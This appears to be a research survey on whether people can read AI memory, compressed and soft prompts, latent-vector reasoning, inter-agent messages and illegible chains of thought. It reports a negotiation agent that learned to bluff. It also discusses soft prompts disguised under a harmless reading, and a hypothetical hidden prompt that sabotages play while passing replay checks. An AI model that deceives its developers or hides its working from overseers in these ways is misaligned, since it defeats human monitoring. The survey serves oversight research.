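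Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the final ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, though its final entry may differ from the June version of The Duck. That is higher than Astra's 62.7% with visible notes, but the Tufa agent could run code, and the two agents were tested on different sets of hidden games.

Reki, the runner-up for the milestone prize, used a method closer to compaction. It asked a Gemma model for one to four actions at a time and kept a running memory of its reflections, which it refreshed about every ten steps. A summary like this can replace a long history and still be text the developer can inspect.

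### A comparison with equal memory

None of these results compares readable and unreadable memory while keeping everything else the same. An experimenter could do this by replaying saved games, a method Duffy and colleagues used for Diplomacy. ARC-AGI-3 suits this well because its games are deterministic, so every replay can start from the same position. The design below is an illustration, and its 2,000-token limit is arbitrary.

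The experimenter saves 50 games partway through, after the agent has discovered some of the rules. The model then gets its earlier history in one of these forms, with the same tools and effort setting each time.

| Memory | What the model receives | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Open summary | Up to 2,000 tokens of text, written in whatever style the model prefers | The developer, as far as the style allows |
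| Encrypted summary | The same text, encrypted in storage and decrypted before the call | The provider |
| Plain-language summary | Up to 2,000 tokens, written so that a person who knows the game can follow it | The developer |
| Non-verbal summary | Learned number vectors that take up the same space as 2,000 tokens | Nobody directly |

The same model should write all the text summaries from the same material, including its private reasoning up to that point. Otherwise, one version could do better because its writer knew more. The experimenter would also need people to play from the plain-language summaries, to confirm that they are easier to follow than the open ones.

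The open and encrypted summaries should produce the same results, apart from chance, since the model reads identical text. A larger difference would point to a fault in the experiment. Comparing the open summary with the plain-language one is more useful. If the model needs more actions with the plain-language summary, the difference is how many actions legibility adds at this length.

The length limit matters because shorthand can fit more facts into the same space. An experimenter should therefore repeat the test with a higher limit for the plain-language summaries. If the model then plays as well as it does with shorthand, legibility takes extra tokens but doesn't lower the score. If the history is short enough, plain-language summaries might do as well even under the original limit, because both versions would fit everything the model needs.

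An outside team could run the text conditions on an open model such as Qwen and save all of the model's written reasoning. Testing OpenAI's compaction item would require OpenAI's help, since only OpenAI can reveal what is in it. OpenAI could decrypt the items from a few ARC-AGI-3 games and publish any text in them alongside the replays. If the text is complete, an experimenter could give it to Astra in place of the encrypted item and see whether the model plays as well as it did with the original.

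## Inputs and messages that are not words

Some inputs consist of learned numbers instead of words, so people couldn't read them even if a company published them. Other prompts fall between these and plain English because they still contain words, but most of the words have been removed.

### Deleting the words a model can do without

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLingua*, shortened long prompts by using a small language model to estimate how predictable each token is from the ones before it. They reasoned that predictable tokens add little information, so their program deletes them and keeps the surprising ones. They measured surprise by perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

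The program first drops whole worked examples from the prompt, then deletes tokens from the examples that remain. It cuts the instructions and the question much less. The team trained the small model to produce text more like the large one's, so that the same tokens would be predictable for both, and left the large model unchanged. The shortened prompt is still text, and a developer can save it in a log.

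The compressed log is harder to read. In one worked example, Sam repacks five boxes of highlighters into packs of six and sells each pack for $3. The compressed version reads "He reanged five of boxes into of six each $3 per." A later line about 110 groups of three pens becomes "ese00 of three".

The table shows how well GPT-3.5 solved school maths problems with different versions of the same worked examples.

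| Worked examples in the prompt | Tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2,366 | 78.9% |
| Compressed by LLMLingua | 446 | 79.1% |
| One complete example | 422 | 77.1% |
| Summarised by GPT-4 | 496 | 71.9% |
| Compressed further by LLMLingua | 117 | 77.3% |
| Whole sentences chosen at random | 195 | 66.7% |
| Summarised further by GPT-4 | 188 | 56.3% |
| None | 11 | 48.8% |

At about 450 tokens, a readable prompt did almost as well as the fragments. One complete example scored two points lower, a gap that could be chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. At under 200 tokens, the fragments did much better than either readable version, random sentences or GPT-4's summaries. But random sentences are a weak alternative, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that the summaries left out reasoning steps. The readable versions may therefore have done worse because they lacked necessary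 information, and a better summary might have closed some of the gap.

Worked examples are also unusually easy to shorten, because they mostly remind a model of a method it partly knows, but a game position contains facts that the model can't guess. Jiang and colleagues give a closer example, in which a user asks for a table of 32 radiation energies in a different format. GPT-3.5 returned all 32 when given the full prompt, but only 12 when the prompt was compressed to about half its length, and many of the accompanying values were garbled. Chess notation would be just as fragile. If the program deleted the first "2" from the row `r2q2k1`, the queen would move from d8 to b8 and the row would have only six squares.

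Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to understand the compressed prompts, but show that GPT-4 can often restore them. One of the restorations is wrong. The original question lists six fruits, a clarinet, a flute and a violin, and asks how many of the items are fruits. GPT-4 turned the compressed version into a fluent question about a basket of six fruits, several of which were not in the original, and left out the instruments. The answer is still six, but the reader no longer has to tell fruits from instruments. Someone who has only the restoration would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

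A later version, LLMLingua-2, needs less computation, but its compressed text is no easier to read. Kummer et al. (2026) explain in *Prompt Compression in the Wild* that it replaces the perplexity rule with a classifier trained to decide which tokens to keep. The classifier has 355 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the original compressor, and Kummer et al. ran it on an Apple laptop chip.

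### One token in place of an instruction

*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) compresses whole instructions into a form that contains no words. The method places a special "gist" token between the instruction and the rest of the input. It then restricts attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it processes later ones, so that tokens after the gist token cannot draw on anything before it. To follow the instruction, the model has to store what it needs at the gist token.

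They trained LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL this way on about 130,000 examples. Either model can then compress a new instruction without further training. The harness runs the instruction through the model once, saves the numbers that the model's layers computed at the gist token, and reuses them in place of the instruction. A person reading a log of the tokens couldn't tell which instruction the model was given, because the gist token is the same symbol for every instruction and only the saved numbers differ.

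The method compressed human-written instructions averaging 26 tokens into one gist token. Human judges preferred LLaMA's answers with the gist token to those of a normally trained version 52.3% of the time. For FLAN-T5 the figure was 40.6%, so that model lost some quality. The method cut computation by up to 40% but running time by only 4.2%, which is a small saving given that people can no longer read the instruction.

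Mu and colleagues also tried replacing each instruction with a single keyword, which is readable and as short as one gist token. For example, a request for a letter asking the boss for a pay rise became "salary". Models trained on these keywords did barely better than models given no instruction. This shows that a gist token can hold more than one word can, but few developers need to fit an instruction into one word. The experiment is also weak evidence about compressing the history of a long game, which contains far more facts than a 26-token instruction.

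### Soft prompts

Gist tokens and LLMLingua both start from a written prompt, so a developer can at least keep the original. A soft prompt is a sequence of number vectors that a model receives in place of words. Training produces it directly from examples of the task, so there is no written original to keep.

A language model normally first looks up a vector for each token. If each vector has *e* numbers, an input of *n* tokens becomes a table *X* with *n* rows and *e* columns. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a second table *P*, with *p* rows of the same width, in front of *X*. The model then processes [*P*; *X*] as if all the rows had come from words.

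Training needs a set of inputs with correct outputs *Y*. The loss measures how improbable the model finds those outputs:

L(P) = −Σ log Pr(Y | [P; X]; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's own parameters, which stay fixed. Each training step works out how a small change to every number in *P* would affect the loss, and moves the numbers in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest form, with a step size η, this is

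P ← P − η · ∂L/∂P.

The loss doesn't reward a vector for being close to a word. The developer saves only *P*, which for five vectors in the largest T5 model is 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers, compared with the model's 11 billion parameters. On a set of language tests, soft prompts for that model matched the results of retraining the whole model. Training a soft prompt requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a developer who can only send text to a provider's model can't train one.

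One way to read a soft prompt is to look up the words whose vectors are closest to each learned vector. Lester and colleagues tried this and found clusters of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally" around a single vector. For a prompt trained on yes-or-no questions, many of them about science, words like "science" and "engineering" came up often. But the words made little sense when read in order.

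Many different vectors have the same nearest word, so that word can be an incomplete description of a vector. Suppose each vector has two numbers, with "hold" at (1, 0) and "attack" at (0, 1). Suppose also that the nearest word is the one with the largest product, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The learned vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.8) both come out as "hold", even though the second also has a large "attack" component and the model receives both numbers. A real vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room for content that the nearest word doesn't show.

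Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far this can go. They chose a text unrelated to the task and trained a soft prompt on

task loss + γ × distance from the chosen text,

with γ usually set to 0.01. The first term rewards vectors that do the task, and the second keeps them near the vectors of the chosen words. They used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 texts, about half of them instructions for other tasks and half random sentences.

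The prompts performed their tasks while their nearest words closely matched the chosen texts. In one case the nearest words exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, while the vectors made GPT-2 sort news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy. Another prompt read as a line of code for keeping a number within a range, and with it the model rated film reviews on a five-point scale about as well as with an ordinary soft prompt. Across all the texts, accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. The average loss of accuracy was about 1.5% whether or not the chosen text correctly described the task.

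Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for these misleading prompts, starting each search from the chosen text, so their results don't show that the nearest words are always irrelevant. The science words that Lester and colleagues found may well be a real clue. But a prompt that does something else could have the same reading, so the words can't confirm what a soft prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues describe how a company could rank job applicants with a soft prompt that discriminates against a minority group, while showing its customers a harmless reading. The problem also grew with model size. Among GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, larger models lost less accuracy when the prompt had to match an unrelated text.

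### Reasoning in hidden vectors

A model writes a chain of thought one token at a time. Before choosing each token, it computes a long vector, called a hidden state, that can reflect several possible continuations. Picking one token discards most of the information in that vector.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that feeds the model's last hidden state back to it as the next input instead of turning it into a word. The model does this for several steps before it returns to writing words. The question and the answer are still text, but the reasoning between them exists only as vectors. Unlike soft prompts, which don't change the model's weights, Coconut requires training the model itself.

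Hao and colleagues report that one of these vectors can hold several possible next steps, which lets the model explore them in parallel before choosing one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that required a lot of search. A written chain of thought can also list several options, but this takes more tokens.

An agent in the route-choice game might use such a vector to represent both routes and a rough estimate of the traffic on each. A developer who saved the vector would see only a list of numbers and could not tell which route the agent favored or whether it had confused the two routes.

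*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares Coconut with CODI, a method that stays closer to written reasoning. CODI trains a model that reasons in vectors to give the right answer and to match, at certain points, the hidden states of a model that writes out its steps. Researchers can compare the vectors with the written steps, but the two models may still reason differently between those points. The experiments use models of up to 4 billion parameters on question-answering data. Agents that play for hundreds of turns pose a different problem, because an error hidden in one turn's vectors can affect all later turns.

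### What agents send to each other

Agents can also exchange vectors. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes LatentMAS, a method that needs no extra training. Each agent reasons in hidden states and passes its internal working memory directly to the next agent. The paper reports that, on a range of reasoning and text-generation tests, these agents were more accurate, used fewer tokens and produced output faster than agents that write to each other.

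These gains come from agents that cooperate on one answer. The paper calls the transfer "lossless" because the receiving agent gets the sender's full working memory, but the developer can't read the message. In AI Diplomacy, researchers could compare a power's promises with its orders because the promises were in English. If France sent Germany a block of hidden states instead, the researchers would see that France had sent a message and that Germany then moved its army, but not what France had offered.

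Agents can drift away from readable language even when every message consists of words. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built agents that bargain over a few books, hats and balls. Each agent has private values for the items, and both score nothing if they fail to agree. The team first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made it fluent but too willing to compromise, so they used reinforcement learning to reward it for its score in negotiations against a copy of itself.

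When they updated both copies, the agents' messages diverged from human language. This is unsurprising, because the reward depended only on the deal. If two agents come to treat an odd phrase as a demand for the hats, that phrase works as well as ordinary English, and they earn no extra reward for using English instead.

Lewis and colleagues kept the language readable in two ways. They updated only one agent and kept its partner fixed after training on human negotiations, so the learner had to use messages that a human-like partner would respond to. They also updated the learner once on the human negotiations after every four reinforcement learning updates.

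The remedy largely worked. Perplexity on messages written by people, which is lower when the model predicts human wording better, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that even this small rise may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English. The learner still improved at its training task, averaging 7.1 points to its partner's 4.2, whereas two copies of the original model had scored about 5.5 each. Against people, it scored 4.3 points to their 5.0 and reached fewer deals than the original model did. People were less tolerant than the partner model of an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand.

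Readable messages didn't make the agents honest. In one negotiation over books and hats, only the hats were worth any points to the agent. It first asked for both, then "gave up" the books in return for the hats, and got the full ten points. The team hadn't programmed this tactic. A developer who read only the messages would see a reasonable compromise, and would have to know the agent's private values to recognise the bluff.

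### Translating internal states into words

Better translations may still be possible, even though the nearest-word method failed. Khashabi and colleagues looked only at where a vector lies among the vectors for words. A translation can instead use the vector's effect on the rest of the model.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, introduced a tool that does this, called the Jacobian lens. It takes the hidden state *h* at some layer partway through the model and estimates which words that state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. They measure how a small change at that layer alters the final layer, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 ordinary prompts:

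J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

The lens then multiplies a particular hidden state by this average, and uses the model's own output step to turn the result into a score for each token:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here *W* is the table the model normally uses to convert its final state into token scores, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The reader gets a short list of the highest-scoring words. The averaging is meant to separate what a state generally makes the model more likely to say from how the model uses that state in one prompt.

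When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote the numbers. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. For a game-playing agent, the lens might show that the model has detected a threat that it leaves out of its output.

A plausible list of words could still be wrong, so Gurnee and colleagues check it by intervening in the model. They can swap the parts of a hidden state that correspond to two words, leave the rest alone, and see what changes. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. If swapping in another country changed the answers to match, that would be good evidence that the model was using this part of its state and that the label was right.

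Researchers can also suppress the states that the lens picks out. When they did, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with more complex reasoning. A third kind of check is to apply the lens to models with a known fault. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". Checks like these test the lens much better than judging whether its words look sensible.

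Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Each label is a single token, so a thought such as "the army can reach Sevastopol through Armenia" would at best appear as a few separate words, with nothing to show how they relate. Readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Most of what the model represents lies outside the part of its state that the lens describes, so a word can be missing from the list even when the model is using the idea.

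A developer also needs access to the model's internal states, which providers don't normally give to outside customers. Researchers can apply the lens to open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives a small example. They would need to test it separately on soft prompts and Coconut's vectors, because the lens's averages come from models reading ordinary text and may not hold for inputs that were never text.

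Even a well-tested translation is weaker evidence than a text the model read. If an agent's context says that Austria has a fleet in Trieste, the developer knows that the model received this fact, and can change the sentence and run the turn again. The developer can't tell from the text whether the model used the fact, and the lens could provide evidence of this that the log can't. But a translation may also have wrong words or leave something out. A reader could check for both problems in GPT-4's basket of fruit by looking at the original prompt, but a soft prompt has no original text to check.

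The best available substitute is to give a model the translation in place of the vectors and compare the results. *Say More with Less* (2024) does something similar with its method, Gist-COCO, which turns gist vectors into word prompts and gives them to other models. The paper reports that these prompts made two Llama models more accurate. The developer of a game-playing agent could count how often the agent chooses the same move from the translation as from the vectors across a set of saved positions.

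Agreement would show that the translation contains enough information for the tested positions, but it would be weaker evidence about other positions. A soft prompt trained to play well except when a particular rival is about to win could pass hundreds of replays, whereas a reader would see a written instruction to do the same in the context on the first turn.

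## Whether people can follow the written reasoning

Most agents still reason in words, but even a developer who has the full text can't always follow it. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" partway through one task. A reader can't tell from that phrase what the model will do next.

### What the reward leaves out

Developers train models to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In one common method, the model writes several replies to the same problem. Each reply earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training program compares it with the rest of the group:

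advantage = the reply's reward − the group's average reward

Suppose two of five replies are right. The average reward is 0.4, so each right reply has an advantage of 0.6 and each wrong one has −0.4. Training then makes every token in the right replies more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If a right reply has the word "marinade" between two lines of arithmetic, training reinforces that word as much as the arithmetic.

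This calculation does not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning. The bargaining agents that Lewis and colleagues trained drifted away from English for a similar reason. Some indirect pressures still favour readable reasoning. The model starts out writing like the people whose text it was trained on, developers often penalise it for moving far from that starting point, and gibberish that confuses the model will make it get fewer answers right. Length penalties can have the opposite effect by encouraging clipped notes.

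Researchers disagree about why strange text appears. It may be noise from an unstable training process that does nothing for the model. It may be a leftover habit that training reinforced because it happened to appear in successful replies. Or it may be a useful private shorthand that expresses reasoning in fewer tokens than English. The dense notation GPT-6 Astra uses in ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can write useful shorthand, though people can decode at least part of it.

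Caleb Biddulph, who introduced the term "vestigial reasoning" for the leftover habit, suggests a test of whether strange text matters in a comment on *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. He would delete the strange tokens from a model's saved reasoning, or replace them with dots in case the extra steps help, and then retrain the model on the cleaned text. If the model answers about as well afterwards, the strange tokens contained nothing it needed. Retraining is important because unfamiliar input alone can make a model do badly. One of Biddulph's own models scored 99.5% with its usual reasoning and 81.3% when he made it answer immediately, and he attributes the drop to confusion.

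### Fourteen models and a truncation test

Arun Jose (2025) gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, with the multiple-choice options removed. Ten of the models were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Qwen's QwQ and Qwen3, and six Claude models. GPT-4o graded the legibility of the reasoning, giving 1 to clear text and higher scores to text that was harder to read.

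Jose's examples come from R1's work on a chemistry question. A passage that scored 1 begins, "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how many organic products are formed". In a passage that scored 5, the name "Sibelius" interrupts the word "benzyne", but the argument is still recognisable. A passage that scored 8 contains "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts".

Jose found that every reasoning model he tested except the Claude models sometimes wrote unreadable passages, then returned to clear text for its final answer. According to his conference abstract, the models that often wrote such passages were R1, R1-Zero and QwQ. The passages were more common late in the reasoning and on harder questions. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote them, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. He reported in the abstract that larger models trained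 in the same way were less legible, but in his blog post he found little relationship between size and legibility.

To test whether QwQ used its unreadable text, Jose cut each chain of thought at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and made the model answer immediately from the text before it. The abstract reports that accuracy fell by 53%, while the blog post reports a 36% increase in wrong answers. Both figures could describe the same result. For example, if 40 answers in 100 were right before the cut and 19 after it, right answers would fall by about 53% and wrong answers would rise from 60 to 81, or by 35%.

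This was a cruder test than Biddulph's. The cut removed everything after the first bad chunk, including any readable reasoning, and left the model with less text to work from. One commenter pointed out that accuracy would fall even if the strange words were useless, as long as some sensible reasoning followed them. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters instead of about 5,000 and got similar results. The smaller chunks make it less likely that the cut removed much readable text within the bad chunk, but it still removed any readable text further on. Cutting fully readable reasoning at the same points would have shown how much stopping early lowers accuracy by itself.

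Another commenter predicted, with 90% confidence, that deleting the illegible content and retraining would reduce these models' performance by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for models whose reasoning is as strange as o3's, partly because it is hard to tell which words matter. He had wanted to try the experiment but never did.

Jose also had QwQ answer each of 100 questions 100 times. If its strange text were a better shorthand than English, the less legible attempts should have been right more often. They were right more often on some questions and less often on others, and the average correlation between legibility and correctness was close to zero (r = 0.061). This is fairly good evidence against a powerful private language in QwQ, but the strange text could still either do nothing or work about as well as English.

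### The same model from another host

Jose accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host open models. His R1 requests went to a host called Targon. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist suspected that the host was at fault. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, three times each, using another host, Novita.

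| R1's host | Mean illegibility score | Reasoning that scored 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.30 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. The post's summary gives Novita's mean score as 2.30. Nothing from Novita scored above 5. Jose had reported that 29.4% of R1's reasoning scored above 7, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that number from the published data.

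According to nostalgebraist, a badly configured host can make R1 produce "token soup", text that looks like randomly chosen words, and this can spoil final answers as well as reasoning. The accuracy figures support this explanation. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was worst, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Selecting questions this way will exaggerate the gap somewhat, but Novita also did better across the whole set. Both hosts appear to have stored the model's numbers at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can check either host against the developer's version.

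Jose found the re-run convincing and accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have tested the model's ability on several hosts before relying on any of them. If an agent starts writing gibberish in the middle of a game, its developer could send a few saved contexts to a second host before blaming the model.

### What counts as unreadable

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (April 2026) describes two problems other than a faulty host: difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and doubt that a language model can grade it reliably. Its author added in a comment to Jose that different grading models gave inconsistent scores, and that graders might be penalising Chinese words that made sense in context.

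GPT-4o objected to one of the three pieces of Novita reasoning that scored 5, partly because its chemical notation might confuse readers who don't know it. A chemist might have read it easily, so a fair test would need readers with the right background.

Language mixing can also affect whether people can follow the reasoning. A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours* cites Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that about 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them, so a reader who knew the language or had a dictionary could follow much of it. Apollo also found more of these words when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops, where a translation would help less.

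The April post also describes an experiment in which QwQ was given complete chains of thought from earlier attempts and answered from each one. The less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after accounting for length. This agrees with Jose's finding that strange text gave QwQ no particular advantage.

After these corrections, Jose's scores are poor evidence about how R1 normally writes. His QwQ results may be more reliable, and he thinks they depend less on the host, though he isn't confident. The truncation test still suggests that something after the cut helped QwQ, but it doesn't show that the unreadable words did.

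### Evidence from o3 and from small models

OpenAI runs o3 itself, so the hosting problem doesn't affect the evidence on that model. Participants in the same discussion cite a study by OpenAI and Apollo in which the word "overshadow" appeared in o3's reasoning up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. This strange wording was more common on science questions than in tests of whether the model would scheme.

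Bronson Schoen, who worked on that study, argues in the discussion that reinforcement learning changes what words mean to a model unless developers step in. He compares this to the way a person's private notes, or the language of an isolated group, can change over time. He also says that o3's pointless repetitions seem to come almost entirely from later safety training. Before that stage, its reasoning had far fewer repeated words but still used terms in new senses.

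In reply, nostalgebraist says that the reasoning of even this earlier version of o3 is much harder to read than any other model's, although several other companies have since built more capable models. In nostalgebraist's view, o3 is an exception that a better training process would have avoided. Schoen answers that other companies may have trained their models' reasoning to look readable, in which case those models can't show what happens without such training. As nostalgebraist points out, Schoen could say this about any readable model, so it is hard to see what observation would count against Schoen's view.

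The Claude models don't settle this. Anthropic has said that it stopped directly training on the reasoning in reinforcement learning from Claude 4.5 onwards, but those models had first learned from the reasoning of earlier Claude models, which had been directly trained on. R1-Zero may be better evidence. Schoen notes that DeepSeek found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read and trained R1 on readable human examples to fix this. That supports his claim that some drift happens without intervention, but nostalgebraist observes that R1-Zero is still far more legible than o3, which suggests that the drift can be fairly mild.

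In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), a team from the SPAR research programme tested the mechanism directly by training small models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on maths problems. The text was strangest when the team made the models choose their words more randomly during training. In several runs, accuracy held steady or rose while the models wrote more and more nonsense.

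In one reply, the model works out how long someone must babysit to afford an $800 phone after trading in an old one for $240. Bits of code and several languages interrupt the sentences, but a patient reader can still find the whole argument: $800 − $240 = $560, and $560 / $80 = 7 weeks. The team found this in nearly all the examples and concluded that the models had learned to ignore the gibberish. Some of the same odd tokens appeared in separate training runs, which suggests that the gibberish isn't completely random.

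The SPAR team also tried to produce a useful shorthand by rewarding replies close to a set length. When the targets were 10 and 500 tokens, the model used about 270 tokens on problems with the 10-token target and got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% for the 500-token target. Stronger pressure didn't lead to compressed reasoning. In one run with a target of 50 tokens for every problem, the model eventually wrote filler to reach exactly that length. Its reply to a question about a race was easy to read but contained no working to check. It said that the speeds "are known" and twice gave the result as 14 metres, which was wrong.

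These experiments make the artefact and leftover-habit explanations more plausible, because they show that a model can keep nonsense it doesn't need. They are weaker evidence against shorthand in large models, because a 7-billion-parameter model may be too small to invent one and the team describes its high-randomness setting as somewhat unrealistic.

### How people rated R1's reasoning

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people to read the reasoning. Participants saw a list of facts about a person and a question about time. One question was who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked at Haigazian University. He worked there from 1965 to 1966 and for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum.

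Four groups of 25 people each saw one kind of reasoning for the same five questions:

- R1's own reasoning, which is long and wandering
- a summary of it in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation of the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, working from R1's reasoning
- a short text that a program assembled by fixed rules, stating how the two periods relate and quoting the fact that answers the question

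Participants rated their agreement with statements about the reasoning from 1 to 5, then rated the effort involved. The table gives a selection.

| Statement or question | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Rule-made text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model reached its answer | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
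| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's reasoning scored worst in every row, but its clarity scores are all above 3, the middle of the scale, so people on average leaned slightly towards agreeing that they could follow it. They found it tiring to read, which is a milder problem than the gibberish in Jose's examples.

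Bhambri and colleagues call their reported scores medians, but 25 people who each answer one question on a scale from 1 to 5 can't produce a median of 4.65, so the figures are probably averages. The paper also reports no significant difference in mental demand between R1's reasoning and the explanations, which is surprising for scores of 4.65 and 2.92. The clarity ratings are more consistent, and R1's reasoning differs significantly from the rule-made text on all of them.

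The team then fine-tuned four smaller models on each kind of reasoning. R1's reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, and the rule-generated text that people liked best did worse than the summaries and explanations. R1's reasoning is also much longer and contains more intermediate work. Either could explain the benefit, so the result doesn't show that models learn better from text because people find it hard to follow.

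A longer paper by the same team, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), raises doubts about whether the content of the reasoning matters at all. The team fine-tuned models on reasoning that cited the wrong facts but ended in the right answer. On the questions about time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after this training, compared with 52.9% after training on correct reasoning and 60.3% after training on answers alone. But a larger Llama model did slightly better after training on correct reasoning, and so did both small models on a set of questions from web searches.

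Participants rated whether they could anticipate the next step, but they were never asked to predict it, and they knew the model's answer from the start. The questions about time were also simple enough for anyone to answer from the facts alone. Reasoning about a 40-round traffic game or a coordinated attack in Diplomacy gives the reader more to keep track of, so the study's ratings may not carry over to such tasks.

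### Reasoning that a weaker model can use

Human readers are slow and expensive, so some researchers use weaker models instead. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on maths, science and law-school logic problems. They gave a much smaller model longer and longer openings from each piece, and checked whether it reached the right answer when it continued from there.

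The main score, called transfer utility, is the smaller model's average accuracy over all these lengths. Suppose there are only four lengths, and the smaller model gets 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% of problems right after reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning. The score is 52.5%. If a different stronger model doesn't show its working until the end, the smaller model might get 10%, 10%, 10% and 90%, for a score of 30%. Reasoning that gives away the answer in its first line would score high on transfer utility, so a second measure checks how evenly the smaller model's first correct answers are spread over the text.

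| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility (of 12) | Rank for brevity (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |

Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is weak (−0.39). Roytburg and colleagues say that the best-performing models rank lowest, and GPT-OSS-120B does, but Kimi and R1 are also among the four most accurate and rank first and third. Long reasoning tends to help the smaller model more (a correlation of 0.68), though the ranking stays broadly similar after adjusting for length. A model that reasons briefly may skip steps that it doesn't need but a weaker reader does.

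The team also asked small models to judge whether a complete piece of reasoning had reached the right answer. On maths problems, their warnings were more reliable when the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after the team adjusted for length, perhaps because the small models didn't know enough science to spot a false claim, however clearly the reasoning presented it. A developer who reads an agent's reasoning about an unfamiliar game may have the same trouble.

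Roytburg and colleagues didn't test people, and the results for R1 suggest that their measure could mislead a developer who wants text for human readers. R1's long reasoning was the third most useful to weaker models, but Bhambri's participants found it the most tiring of the four kinds of reasoning in that study. Unlike a small model, a person gets bored or frustrated by 4,000 tokens of second thoughts. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Roytburg's compared models and Bhambri's compared versions of the same reasoning.

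### Training a model to be followed

Developers could reward clear reasoning directly. In an early attempt, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) trained a stronger model, the prover, against a weaker one, the verifier. The verifier learns to reject wrong solutions, including ones the prover writes to fool it, and the prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. Schoen cites this work as evidence of a "monitorability tax", meaning that a model gives up some accuracy for solutions that are easier to check. If so, training only for correct answers will tend to favour text that is harder to follow, even when nobody intends it.

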